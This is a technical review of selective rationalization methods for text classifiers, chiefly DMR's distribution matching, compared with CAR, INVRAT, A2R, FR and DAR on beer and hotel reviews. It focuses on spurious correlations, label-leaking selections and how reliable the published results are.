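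*Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) alternates between inferring environments and training the invariant model, so that each step can improve the other. Lin and colleagues' proof that pooled inputs and labels cannot identify the invariant features without further assumptions still applies to this method. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for graph data, where two methods for inferring environments did worse than ordinary training, and success required an assumption about how the strengths of the invariant and spurious correlations compare across environments.

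Lin and colleagues propose dividing the data into environments using additional information about each example, such as its date or location. One network learns the division that maximizes the invariance penalty, while the model is trained to minimize it. Their penalty has the same form as INVRAT's gap, so the approach should carry over to INVRAT. For beer reviews, the additional information could be the brand or the review date. Someone would still have to choose information related to changes in the spurious correlation, but wouldn't have to define the environments by hand.

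### Creating environments by swapping text

Researchers can also create new environments instead of dividing existing data into them. *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) does this for graphs. Its method, DIR, splits each graph into a rationale and a remainder, then combines the rationale with remainders from other graphs. Training minimizes the average loss over these combinations plus a penalty on how much the loss varies between them.

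Swapping remainders should matter little if the generator selects the informative part, but if it leaves that part in the remainder, swapping changes the prediction and the loss varies. In the gueuze example, swapping would break the link between the overall sentence and the score, a change that might never occur across training environments based on brand.

Wu and colleagues tested DIR on artificial graphs in which one of three shapes determined the label and the attached base was a spurious clue. When the base agreed with the label in 90% of the training graphs, DIR reached 39.9% test accuracy, compared with 33.6% for ordinary training and 35.1% for invariant risk minimization. Guessing would give about 33%. DIR still mostly failed to find the correct shape. Of the five connections it ranked highest, only 19% belonged to that shape, compared with 15% for the best competing method.

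Wu and colleagues also tested DIR on an existing dataset that represents sentences from film reviews as graphs of words. DIR's accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 81.4% for ordinary training and 81.7% for DIR without the variance penalty. They show plausible examples of selected words, such as "majestic achievement", but didn't measure the quality of these rationales. Their comparison with invariant risk minimization is weak evidence against that method, because they gave it random partitions, which don't differ systematically.

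### Searching for shortcuts automatically

When nobody knows the correlate in advance, a program can search for it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to read unlabelled training texts and propose surface patterns, each written as code that returns true or false for any text. It keeps the patterns that are statistically associated with a label in each of two separate parts of the data. To test whether a classifier relies on a pattern, it uses a language model to edit the pattern out while preserving the meaning, then measures how much the prediction changes.

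The second test matters because a classifier may not use every correlation in the data. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the search produced ten patterns, including negation and words shared by both sentences. BERT, a pretrained language model, relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, relied on six.

On online comments labelled for toxicity, the patterns recovered six of eight demographic identities without access to the identity labels. Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns to form balanced groups and retrained BERT's final layer on them. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% reported for groups that people had labelled. But the advantage depended on the training method. With another debiasing technique, the patterns gave 66.0%, while groups based on simple word statistics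 gave 69.3%.

Such patterns could supply environments for INVRAT. Searching for them could in principle find the comma or full stop at the start of the film reviews, and splitting the reviews by whether the mark agreed with the label would then expose it. Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test this combination, and their use of the patterns doesn't involve rationales.

The beer reviews would be harder for Ravuru and Srivastava's method. They acknowledge that it can't find shortcuts that no simple rule expresses, such as topic and style. A rule can check whether a sentence contains the word "palate", but reviewers often describe a beer's taste without naming the aspect. In two collections of film reviews, the search found patterns associated with sentiment, but none of those it could test had a significant effect on BERT's predictions. Each film review had a single sentiment label, so the experiment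 couldn't show whether the method would detect a classifier that used praise for a beer's taste to predict its smell rating.

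## How does matching the rationale to the full text work, and what did its tests show?

DMR compares each text with its own rationale, so it needs no environments. Huang and colleagues reason that a rationale should contain the words a classifier uses, so the classifier should process the rationale much as it processes the full text. In their example, a well-trained sentiment classifier reading the review "this is a great movie" relies mainly on "great movie", so it should compute similar internal features and similar probabilities whether or not it also receives "this is a".

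The MMI criterion concerns only the rationale and the label, so it doesn't require the predictor to process the rationale and the full text similarly. A dash that indicates a negative label satisfies the criterion even if the predictor processes the dash and the full review quite differently. DMR therefore adds two terms to the predictor's loss, one comparing the features of the rationale and the full text and the other comparing their output probabilities.

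### Matching the features

Before a neural classifier computes probabilities, it turns the text into a list of numbers called features. During training, DMR's predictor processes every review in a batch twice, once in full and once reduced to its rationale. The feature-matching loss measures the distance between the two resulting feature distributions.

The method uses a distance called central moment discrepancy (CMD). Zellinger, Lughofer and colleagues introduced CMD in *Central Moment Discrepancy (CMD) for Domain-Invariant Representation Learning* (2017) to help classifiers cope with new kinds of data. They trained a classifier on labelled reviews of one kind of product, such as books, and used CMD to make its features for those reviews resemble its features for unlabelled reviews of another kind, such as kitchen appliances. Over 12 such pairs, average accuracy on the new kind of product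 rose from 75.2% to 79.8%.

The central moment of order $k$ is the average of the deviations from the mean, each raised to the power $k$. The second is the variance, the third is related to how lopsided a distribution is, and the fourth gives extra weight to values far from the mean. With $x$ for the full texts and $z$ for the rationales, DMR's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{fm}=\|\mu^x-\mu^z\|+\sum_{k=2}^{5}\|c_k^x-c_k^z\|,\qquad c_k^x=\frac{(f_1^x-\mu^x)^k+\dots+(f_N^x-\mu^x)^k}{N}.$$

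Here $f_i^x$ is the list of features for text $i$, $\mu^x$ is the average over the $N$ texts in the batch, $c_k^x$ is the central moment of order $k$, and the double bars give the length of the vector of differences. The formula raises each feature to the power $k$ separately.

Suppose there is a single feature and a batch of two reviews. The full texts have feature values of 0.2 and 0.8, and both rationales have a value of 0.5:

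| Moment | Full texts | Rationales | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.0081 | 0 | 0.0081 |
| Fifth | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loss is 0.0981. Comparing only the means would show no difference, even though the feature's value differs between the two full texts but not between the two rationales. If the rationales had values of 0.3 and 0.9 instead, the loss would be 0.1, all from the difference in means.

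Zellinger and colleagues stop at the fifth moment because the first five describe the shape of a distribution well and take little computation. In their experiments, accuracy changed by less than 0.5% when they used three, four, six or seven moments instead. Higher terms can also contribute less. For one feature between 0 and 1, the paper's upper bound on a term falls from about 0.55 for the second moment to about 0.17 for the fifth.

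The full definition of CMD has infinitely many terms, including some that combine several features, and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The practical version is weaker because it compares each feature separately. For example, if two full texts have the feature pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), and their rationales have (0, 1) and (1, 0), the loss is zero even though neither rationale has the same features as either full text.

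The loss also doesn't depend on which rationale belongs to which text. If one review has a feature value of 0.2 for the full text and 0.8 for the rationale, and another has the reverse, the full texts and the rationales have the same distribution and the loss is again zero. Feature matching alone would therefore not penalize a predictor that treats a favourable review's rationale like an unfavourable review.

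### Matching the output

The second loss does compare each rationale with its own text. It requires a separate classifier, the teacher, which learns beforehand to predict labels from full texts. The teacher assigns each review a probability $\hat{p}_t(y)$ for every label $y$, and the predictor learns to reproduce these probabilities from the rationale:

$$\mathcal{L}_{om}=-\sum_y \hat{p}_t(y)\log \hat{p}(y).$$

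Knowledge distillation trains one network on the output probabilities of another, usually to compress a large network into a small one. The probabilities contain more information than the labels do, since a review given a 70% probability of being positive is less clear-cut than one given 99%, even if both are labeled positive. Huang and colleagues argue that a label alone gives the predictor too little to learn from.

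For the 70% review, the matching loss is 0.88 bits if the predictor also outputs 70%, 1.10 if it outputs 90%, and 2.00 if it outputs 99%. But the ordinary classification loss for a positive review keeps falling as the output approaches 100%. With equal weights, the sum of the two losses is lowest at 85%, halfway between the teacher's probability and the label. Output matching therefore discourages the predictor from becoming more certain than the full text warrants, if the teacher's probabilities are reasonable.

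### Only the predictor learns from the matching losses

Training has two stages. In the first, the teacher learns from full texts. In the second, the generator and the predictor learn together, with these losses:

$$\min_c\;\mathcal{L}_{cls}+\lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{fm}+\lambda_4\mathcal{L}_{om},\qquad \min_g\;\mathcal{L}_{cls}+\Omega(m).$$

Here $c$ is the predictor, $g$ the generator, $\mathcal{L}_{cls}$ the cross-entropy between the label and the predictor's output, and $\Omega(m)$ the penalty that keeps rationales short and continuous. In outline:

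```
# stage 1
train teacher on full texts X and labels Y

# stage 2, for each batch
m = generator(X)
Z = m * X
loss_cls = cross_entropy(Y, predictor(Z))
loss_fm  = CMD(features(X), features(Z))
loss_om  = cross_entropy(teacher(X), predictor(Z))
update predictor to lower loss_cls + lambda3 * loss_fm + lambda4 * loss_om
update generator to lower loss_cls + length_penalty(m)
```

The matching losses do not appear in the generator's objective, and Huang and colleagues block their gradients from reaching the generator. So DMR never directly rewards the generator for selecting text that resembles the full review. This prevents the generator from reducing the matching losses by selecting more words, which would otherwise be easy because the full text matches itself perfectly.

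Matching affects the generator only by changing the predictor. The generator learns to select words that help the current predictor find the correct label. If matching makes the predictor respond more strongly to "great" and less to "this", selecting "great" lowers the classification loss by more than before, and the generator will select it more often. If matching changes the predictor's features without changing which words it responds to, the generator learns nothing from the matching.

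Huang and colleagues point out that rationale F1 depends only on which words the generator selects, so a higher F1 means that the generator has benefited. This doesn't explain why it benefits. The predictor is never trained to predict labels from full texts, because both its classification loss and its output-matching loss use the rationale. Full texts affect it only through the feature loss, which uses no labels. It is unclear whether this indirect influence can separate the basis of a label from features that merely correlate with it.

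### The game between factual and counterfactual rationales

The losses above are written for RNP, but the experiments used CAR, a more elaborate design that did particularly well in preliminary tests. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced CAR, which selects evidence for each class separately. From a beer review with a positive appearance rating, it selected "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention" as positive evidence and "really light body like water" as negative evidence.

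For the positive class, CAR sets up a game between three models. A factual generator selects words from positive reviews, and a counterfactual generator selects words from negative ones. A discriminator receives one of these selections and estimates the probability that it came from a positive review. Both generators are trained to raise this probability, which makes the discriminator's estimate more accurate for positive reviews and less accurate for negative ones. A second game does the same for the negative class.

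Suppose "delicious" occurs in 40% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones, while commas occur in 95% of both. If the factual generator selects commas, the counterfactual generator can select them equally often, and the discriminator can do no better than chance. If the factual generator selects "delicious" wherever it occurs, the counterfactual generator can find it in only 5% of the negative reviews. If the classes are the same size, a selected "delicious" then comes from a positive review with probability 0.40/0.45, or 89%. The factual generator therefore does best by selecting words that are much more common in its own class.

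Chang and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which words occur independently of each other once the label is known, and the generators select each word independently. If the factual generator selects word $i$ in a share $p_i$ of its reviews, and a share $Q_i$ of the other class's reviews contain the word, the counterfactual generator's best response is to select it in a share

$$q_i=\min(p_i,Q_i).$$

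This protects CAR against mask correlation even before DMR adds matching. If the factual generator signals "positive" with a comma, the counterfactual generator can copy the signal. It doesn't protect against feature correlation, because praise for a beer's taste is more common in reviews with a good aroma rating, and the counterfactual generator can't find as much of it in other reviews.

In practice, a single network for each class serves as both generators. It receives the review's true label as two extra numbers attached to every word vector, and the label determines which role it plays. Giving the generator the label would be risky in RNP, because it could encode the label in its selections. Yu and colleagues' introspective generator learned to do this even though it received only a predicted label. CAR relies on the counterfactual role to prevent it.

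At test time the true label is normally unknown, so CAR uses the factual role for both classes and produces two rationales for every review, one as evidence for each label. DMR uses the label that the teacher predicts from the full text, so the teacher remains part of the system after training and its prediction influences which words the reader sees as the explanation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, report that DMR has one generator and three predictors, with about twice as many parameters as RNP.

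### Rationale quality compared with CAR

Huang and colleagues compared DMR with CAR on all six aspects of the beer and hotel reviews, with 10% to 12% of the words selected. They took CAR's scores from the 2019 paper but left out its scores for RNP, which the table below restores. All figures are rationale F1:

| Aspect | RNP | CAR | DMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 56.2 | 59.9 | 64.7 |
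| Beer: aroma | 57.3 | 40.1 | 54.3 |
| Beer: palate | 47.5 | 50.9 | 51.7 |
| Hotel: location | 48.6 | 51.7 | 53.1 |
| Hotel: service | 39.1 | 41.1 | 43.3 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 33.0 | 31.2 | 33.7 |

DMR scores higher than CAR in every row, by margins ranging from 0.8 points for palate to 14.2 for aroma. The aroma lead is less impressive because plain RNP did better than both methods. Chang and colleagues suspect that CAR struggled with aroma because annotators often marked passages containing both praise and criticism. A method that selects evidence for only one class misses part of such a passage and may then fill its quota with favourable words about something else.

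DMR also selected slightly more text for aroma than CAR did, 11.7% of the words against 10.3%, and the amount selected affects the score on this aspect. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues ran their system without either matching loss, and it scored 33.2 with 7.7% of the words and 50.0 with 12.9%. Interpolating linearly between these results gives about 46 at DMR's length, so matching may account for roughly eight of the 14 points.

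The CAR score of 31.2 for cleanliness appears to be wrong. Liu and colleagues, also citing the 2019 paper, give it as 33.9. That paper reports that CAR had the best score in five of six cases, all but aroma, which can't be true if RNP's 33.0 for cleanliness was higher. If 33.9 is correct, DMR was 0.2 points behind CAR.

For this comparison, Huang and colleagues gave DMR the true labels of the test reviews, on the grounds that CAR had used them too. Chang and colleagues, however, write that CAR did not use them to generate rationales, although the correct class is still needed to decide which of CAR's two rationales to score. Nearly all the annotated beer reviews are positive, so with the true label DMR nearly always had to select positive evidence. With a label predicted by the teacher, it would sometimes have had to select negative evidence instead.

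### What each loss contributes

The best evidence for matching comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what they contribute. Huang and colleagues trained DMR in full, without feature matching, and without either matching loss, for three beer aspects at four lengths. These are the F1 scores at the two middle lengths:

| Aspect and approximate share selected | Neither loss | Output matching only | Both losses |
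|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, 12% | 59.6 | 63.5 | 66.1 |
| Aroma, 13% | 50.0 | 52.6 | 56.1 |
| Palate, 12% | 49.8 | 50.9 | 53.6 |
| Appearance, 16% | 59.4 | 64.0 | 67.5 |
| Aroma, 16% | 36.8 | 52.3 | 53.4 |
| Palate, 16% | 42.7 | 43.2 | 51.4 |

Both losses helped in all 12 combinations of aspect and length. Together they added nearly seven points on average, about half from each. Since everything else stayed the same, this is better evidence for matching than a comparison between different systems. Chance is also unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because the results all went in the same direction.

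The size of the improvement is less certain. Without either loss, the aroma score falls from 50.0 to 36.8 when the selected share rises from 13% to 16%, then recovers to 52.2 at 24%. This dip has no obvious reason and may have been a bad training run, but the 16% case supplies more than a third of the total gain from output matching. The GitHub user kochsnow warns in the notes on DMR's published code, *Distribution Matching Rationalization*, that results vary even with the same random seed, and advises running each setting several times from different starting points. The paper gives a single score for each setting and no measure of variation.

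Huang and colleagues also tried two other distances in place of CMD. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares distributions through the similarity of every pair of examples, and CORAL compares how the features vary together. With about 10% to 12% of the words selected, the F1 scores were:

| Distance | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMD | 64.7 | 54.3 | 51.7 |
| MMD | 62.9 | 42.4 | 41.0 |
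| CORAL | 61.9 | 51.6 | 42.0 |

CMD scored best on every aspect, but the other two distances did worse on palate than CAR, which scored 50.9 without any matching. If matching the distributions caused the improvement, one would expect any sensible distance to help somewhat. The result could reflect poor tuning, particularly for MMD, which needs a setting for how quickly similarity falls with distance. Zellinger and colleagues could not get competitive results from MMD without searching for good settings, whereas CMD needed no such search in their experiments. The computation CMD requires also grows in proportion to the number of examples, while MMD's grows with the square.

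DMR has two settings of its own, the weights $\lambda_3$ and $\lambda_4$ on the matching losses. Huang and colleagues varied both and found that overall performance was not sensitive to either.

### Predicting labels from the rationales

If the predictor treats rationales much like full texts, it should predict labels from them about equally well. Huang and colleagues report the following F1 scores, which here compare predicted labels with actual ones:

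| Input | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationales | 90.3 | 85.8 | 81.4 |
| Full texts | 91.7 | 86.2 | 80.5 |

Scores with the rationales and with the full texts differed by at most 1.4 points, and the rationales did slightly better for palate. The researchers take this as a sign that a classifier can work almost as well from the rationales as from full texts.

The test is weaker than it seems because DMR's generator receives a label before it selects any words. If that was the true label, the selection could reveal the answer. If it was the teacher's prediction, the generator selected words to support a decision already made from the full text, so the predictor would tend to agree with the teacher even if those words weren't the reason for the teacher's decision. For a similar reason, Liu and colleagues leave the accuracy column blank for DMR and CAR in their tables.

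### A later comparison with RNP

In 2022, Liu and colleagues ran DMR's published code on the beer reviews, adjusted to select about as many words as the annotators had marked. They also tuned RNP for the same task:

| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 72.3 | 58.1 | 65.5 |
| DMR | 70.7 | 59.3 | 52.0 |

By these figures, DMR was no better than the basic design it was meant to improve, and for palate it was much worse. A failure to get DMR working properly is unlikely to explain this, because the scores are close to or higher than those in the original ablation at similar lengths. Huang and colleagues reported 67.5 for appearance, 53.4 for aroma and 53.6 for palate.

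RNP's score is less stable than DMR's. In their 2023 paper, Liu and colleagues list the same DMR scores next to RNP scores from another paper, where RNP selected one whole sentence per review and reached only 51.0 for palate. DMR's palate score therefore ranges from one point above RNP's to 13.5 points below it, depending on who ran RNP and how. Liu and colleagues were also promoting a method of their own in both papers, but this gave them no reason to favour RNP over DMR.

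DMR may be most useful when rationales have to be very short. Liu and colleagues' 2022 method easily beat it when rationales were as long as the annotators', but DMR scored slightly higher when only about 12% of the words were selected for the appearance aspect. Liu and colleagues suggest that giving the generator the label helps when so few words can be selected.

### Why the comparison with INVRAT is unfair

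Huang and colleagues also compared DMR with INVRAT on the beer reviews, and DMR had the higher F1 in eight of nine cases. The last column below comes from their ablation and shows how their system did without either matching loss, at roughly the same lengths:

| Aspect | Length | INVRAT | DMR | DMR without matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Short | 29.3 | 48.6 | 45.2 |
| Appearance | Middle | 53.5 | 56.4 | 59.4 |
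| Appearance | Long | 60.7 | 62.9 | 60.8 |
| Aroma | Short | 32.4 | 36.7 | 33.2 |
| Aroma | Middle | 42.6 | 49.4 | 36.8 |
| Aroma | Long | 53.8 | 55.1 | 52.2 |
| Palate | Short | 24.9 | 43.2 | 45.3 |
| Palate | Middle | 48.0 | 44.0 | 42.7 |
| Palate | Long | 33.9 | 38.4 | 37.5 |

The INVRAT scores come from Chang and colleagues, who trained it on a selection of 10,000 reviews with highly correlated aspect ratings. Huang and colleagues could not obtain that selection, so they prepared their data as the CAR paper did, starting from Lei and colleagues' filtered reviews. This gave them 27,000 to 34,000 training reviews per aspect. DMR therefore had about three times as much data and an easier task.

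RNP's scores roughly indicate how much easier the filtered reviews are than the correlated ones. For appearance, it scored 56.2 on the filtered reviews with 11.9% of the words selected, but 8.1 on the correlated reviews with 7.9% selected. This gap is more than twice DMR's largest lead over INVRAT. Some of the gap comes from the difference in rationale length and from the fixed blocks in INVRAT's experiment, but RNP's precision also fell from 72.0% to 13.5%.

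The last column of the table supports the same conclusion. Even without matching, DMR's underlying system beat INVRAT's published score in six of the nine cases. For short appearance rationales, that system scored 45.2 with 8.8% of the words selected, compared with INVRAT's 29.3 at 7.9%. Most of DMR's 19-point lead in that row therefore came from something other than distribution matching.

The two papers don't seem to have measured recall in the same way either. For long aroma rationales, both methods selected about 25% of the words with a precision of 44.7%, so their recall should be the same, but DMR's is 71.8% and INVRAT's is 67.4%. The published figures for palate imply that annotators marked about 15% of the words in INVRAT's test and 12.4% in DMR's. High recall is harder to reach when more words are marked, so this difference puts INVRAT at a disadvantage. The two sets of figures agree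 for appearance.

With about 16% of the words selected, DMR scored 56.4 for appearance in the comparison with INVRAT but 67.5 in the ablation. Huang and colleagues don't explain the gap. When discussing INVRAT, they mention that the teacher's predictions can replace the true labels, so they may have used predicted labels for the INVRAT comparison and true ones for the ablation, which may have put DMR at a disadvantage in the comparison.

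INVRAT outperformed DMR only for palate at the middle length, even though INVRAT was trained on harder data. DMR selected a smaller share of the words in that test, 15.7% compared with 18.1%, but its precision was also lower, at 39.4% compared with 44.0%. A fair comparison would require training both methods on the same correlated reviews, with the same length limits. DMR's published experiments don't include this test, so they don't show how well it would handle the correlations INVRAT was designed for.

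## Can matching the full text tell a cause from a correlate?

DMR makes it harder for the generator and predictor to communicate through a code, but it doesn't train either network to favor the sentence about smell in the gueuze review over the one about the beer overall. The full text contains both sentences, so matching it doesn't show which one the score is based on.

Huang and colleagues don't claim that matching the full text can tell a cause from a correlate. They argue that earlier methods neglect the relationship between the rationale and the full text, and they offer matching as a way to make rationales more faithful. Liu and colleagues (2025) list DMR among the remedies for degeneration, which use the full text to keep the two networks from overfitting to uninformative rationales. The calculations below apply DMR's published losses to the gueuze model and appear in neither paper.

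### What the teacher passes on

A teacher trained on full texts becomes more accurate by using every sentence that predicts the label. In the gueuze model, the best possible teacher assigns a positive score a probability of 98.8% if the smell and overall sentences are both favourable, but 50% if only the smell sentence is. The overall sentence therefore has a large effect on the teacher's output, even though the score isn't based on that sentence.

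Real classifiers behave similarly. In the film experiment with added commas and full stops, the full-text classifier lost almost five points of accuracy when the link between mark and label was reversed. In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on one aspect of the beer reviews and tested them on the others. BERT predicted the untrained aspects better than a smaller network that did equally well on the trained one. Some success is expected because the ratings are correlated, but BERT's advantage suggests that it drew more on text about the other aspects, so a stronger teacher may rely more on spurious text.

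Suppose the teacher outputs the true probabilities $P(Y|X)$ and the mask depends only on the text. The expected output-matching loss then equals the expected classification loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{X}\Big[-\sum_y P(y|X)\log\hat p(y|Z)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\big[-\log\hat p(Y|Z)\big].$$

The text determines the rationale and the predictor's output, so weighting the loss by the teacher's probabilities gives the same result as averaging it over the labels that such texts receive. This holds for every generator and predictor, so with unlimited data, output matching would only multiply the predictor's loss by $1+\lambda_4$.

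In the gueuze model, when the generator selects a favourable smell sentence, the teacher's output is 98.8% in 82% of cases and 50% in the rest, which averages 90%. A favourable overall sentence gives the same average. The loss is 0.469 bits for either sentence, so they remain tied. If the overall sentence matched the score 92% of the time, selecting it would make both losses about 0.07 bits lower than selecting the smell sentence.

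An imperfect teacher can break the tie in favour of whichever sentence it uses. Suppose it uses only the overall sentence and outputs 90% or 10%. If the generator selects a favourable smell sentence, the teacher's average output is only 75.6%. With equal weights on the two losses, the predictor then outputs about 83% instead of 90%, and its classification loss rises from 0.47 to 0.50 bits. The loss for the overall sentence stays at 0.47, so the generator now gets a lower loss by selecting the spurious text. A teacher that used only the smell sentence would have the opposite effect, but ordinary training on full texts doesn't produce such a teacher.

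Feature matching doesn't help here either. A predictor that responds only to the overall sentence computes the same features from the full review as from that sentence alone, so its feature-matching loss is zero.

### When the generator receives the label

The equality above fails for the version of DMR that Huang and colleagues tested, because CAR's generator also receives the label. Two identical texts with different labels can therefore have different rationales.

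Suppose a text is positive 70% of the time, and the generator selects a comma when the label is positive and a full stop when it is negative. A single predictor trained on labels alone could use this code to reach a loss of zero. But the teacher never receives the label, so its target is 70% for both marks. With equal weights on the label and the teacher's target, the predictor settles at 85% for the comma and 35% for the full stop, and its classification loss is 0.35 bits. That is still lower than the 0.88 bits it would get from the text without the code, so the code still reduces the loss, but by less than it did with labels alone.

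Output matching therefore discourages a code that makes the predictor more certain than the text warrants. The effect is small for clear-cut reviews, where the teacher's probability is already close to the label. It disappears if the generator receives the teacher's predicted label instead of the true one, because the mask then depends only on the text again.

### Less noise during training

If matching doesn't change the best solution, its benefit must come from how it affects learning from a finite sample or the course of training. *A statistical perspective on distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) shows that a teacher with the true probabilities reduces the variance of the student's training loss. This is because the observed label is only one of those a text could have received, while the teacher's probabilities account for all of them.

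In the gueuze model, 90% of reviews with a favourable smell sentence have a positive score. Those labels, coded as ones and zeros, have a variance of 0.09. The teacher's probabilities for the same reviews have a variance of 0.035, so a predictor needs fewer reviews to learn the correct average. But the figures are identical for the overall sentence, so the lower noise gives the smell sentence no advantage.

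An imperfect teacher also introduces bias. In *Why distillation helps* (2020), an earlier version of the same work, the penalty for this bias grows with the squared distance between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones. The analysis assumes that teacher and student learn from different examples, but DMR trains both on the same reviews. A teacher that has nearly memorized those reviews outputs probabilities close to the labels, so replacing the labels with its probabilities removes little noise.

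*SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar, 2026) proves a stronger result for a perfect teacher. At the student's best solution, the gradient is zero for every example, so random sampling no longer disturbs training. The proof requires a student that can reproduce the teacher's probability for every input. DMR's predictor can't, because it doesn't receive the omitted words. Given only a favourable smell sentence, it has to output 90% whether the teacher's answer is 98.8% or 50%.

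According to *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), a survey of this theory, the best teacher is the one whose probabilities are closest to the true probabilities, even if another teacher is more accurate. For the gueuze review, that teacher uses the overall sentence.

### Why a code becomes harder to read

Output matching usually does little to prevent a code based on the text alone. If the generator can predict the teacher's output from the review, it can encode that prediction in punctuation, and the predictor can reproduce it.

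Feature matching is a better safeguard, because the same predictor has to process both full reviews and rationales. Suppose every full review contains a dash, and the generator selects a dash from negative reviews only. A feature that detects dashes is then 1 for all full reviews but for only half of the rationales. The means differ by 0.5, the second central moments by 0.25 and the fourth by 0.0625, which gives a loss of 0.81. A feature that is high for favourable words and low for unfavourable ones could have similar values for full reviews and good rationales, so the loss pushes the predictor towards such features.

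This safeguard is limited because central moment discrepancy (CMD) compares whole batches, so swapping feature values between two reviews does not change it. A dash selected from a negative review could have the features of a full positive review, and a comma selected from a positive review could have those of a full negative one. The predictor can learn this reversed reading and still keep the classification and output-matching losses low. It would then misclassify both full reviews, but none of DMR's losses penalizes those errors.

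Comparing each rationale with its own text would reveal the exchange. DMR permits this exchange, but the example doesn't show that training tends to produce it, since it may be hard for a real network to give a lone dash the same features as a whole positive review. F1 scores were higher with matching in the ablation, which didn't measure whether the generator used fewer codes.

### A2R: comparing hard and soft selection

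*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics* proposes A2R ("attention to rationale"), which does compare each text with its own rationale. The generator gives every word an attention weight. One predictor receives only the words with the highest weights, while a second receives the whole text, with each word scaled by its weight. A penalty based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much the two predictors' label probabilities differ. If one outputs 90% and the other 50%, the divergence is 0.15 bits.

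Each predictor learns from its own classification loss and this penalty. The generator learns from the penalty and the attention-based predictor's loss, but not from the rationale predictor's classification loss. After training, only the rationale predictor is used, so unselected words still can't enter its input.

Soft weights are meant to escape interlocking, which results from the concave loss of hard selection. The paper proves that the loss with soft weights is convex under certain assumptions, so the generator can't get stuck on the wrong sentence in this way. But the loss is usually lowest when both sentences get some weight, which is why attention alone makes a poor rationale. The penalty counteracts this because the two predictors' outputs match most easily when the weight is concentrated on the selected words.

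On ordinary beer reviews, A2R raised F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 for aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate, but made no difference for appearance, where interlocking was mild. The gains were much larger when an added comma or full stop matched the label 80% of the time. In that test, F1 rose from 3.4 with RNP to 53.2 with A2R for aroma, and from 0.6 to 43.5 for palate. A2R still selected the sentence with the added mark in about 30% of these reviews.

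In that test, the MMI criterion already favoured the genuine passages, so A2R only had to help training find them. But in the gueuze review, the criterion doesn't favour the smell sentence over the overall sentence. A2R's attention-based predictor can use both sentences together, and nothing in its loss favours the smell sentence.

### FR: one encoder for both networks

FR ("folded rationalization"), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2022, has no matching loss. The generator and predictor share an encoder, the part of the network that turns words into features, and each adds only a small layer of its own. The encoder receives gradients from both tasks, so it has to represent full texts well enough to select from them and rationales well enough to classify them.

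Liu and colleagues use a theorem to explain why this should prevent codes. They call a word uninformative if it adds nothing about the label, whatever other words are known. They argue that, at the optimum of the loss, the predictor gives the same output for any two rationales made up only of such words, so it could no longer distinguish a dash from a comma.

They acknowledge that the analysis concerns idealized models, but one step in the proof is also doubtful. They infer from an unchanged mask that the encoder's features for each word are unchanged, but the generator's final layer reduces many features to a single probability, and different features can give the same probability.

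The theorem wouldn't cover feature correlation in any case, because the gueuze review's sentence about the beer overall is informative. In one published failure of this kind, FR selected positive remarks about breakfast and friendly staff as its rationale for a hotel's cleanliness.

FR still performed well in experiments. It scored 82.8 for appearance, 73.4 for aroma and 67.0 for palate, compared with 72.3, 58.1 and 65.5 for RNP in the same study. It also improved on RNP by 7 to 11 points in all three hotel aspects.

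### DAR: testing the rationale with a full-text classifier

Liu and colleagues' 2023 method, DAR ("discriminatively aligned rationalization"), is based on the observation that RNP's predictor may fail on full texts. When they trained RNP on hotel reviews, its predictor classified about 96% of the rationales correctly for each aspect. On the full reviews, its accuracy was 79.5% for location and about 50%, or chance level, for service and cleanliness.

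Liu and colleagues then trained RNP for the service aspect with five settings. The model with the lowest accuracy on full texts (50%) also had the lowest rationale F1 (26.3), and the model with the highest accuracy (96%) had the highest F1 (38.2). Results from five models are limited evidence, but the pattern fits the idea that predictors that depend on codes fail on ordinary text.

DAR first trains a separate classifier on full texts and then freezes it. During the main training, the frozen classifier receives the rationale, and the generator learns to select words that let this classifier predict the correct label. The gradient passes through the frozen classifier and changes only the generator, whereas DMR's matching losses change only the predictor. In DAR, selecting a dash therefore helps the generator only if the dash is informative to the frozen classifier, which learned from full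 reviews and was never trained with the generator to treat a dash as a code for a label.

Liu and colleagues criticize DMR and A2R, correctly noting that similar outputs don't guarantee similar inputs. They also object that the extra modules train from scratch alongside the other networks, which may distort what they learn. This second objection doesn't apply to DMR's teacher, which Huang and colleagues train beforehand.

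The theorem for DAR states that, at the optimum, the predictor gives the same output for the rationale and for the full text. The proof is incomplete, because none of the losses involves the predictor's output for the full text. In practice, the predictor classified between 89% and 98% of full texts correctly, even though it wasn't trained on any.

The following tests deliberately induced a failure. In the first two, the predictor started with 20 rounds of training on the first sentence only. In the last, the generator started with a code that matched the label about 75.5% of the time. The figures are rationale F1:

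| Test | RNP | A2R | FR | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence, aroma | 11.0 | 46.3 | 70.6 | 74.2 |
| First sentence, palate | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52.9 | 59.8 |
| Planted code, palate | 8.8 | not tested | 51.0 | 49.7 |

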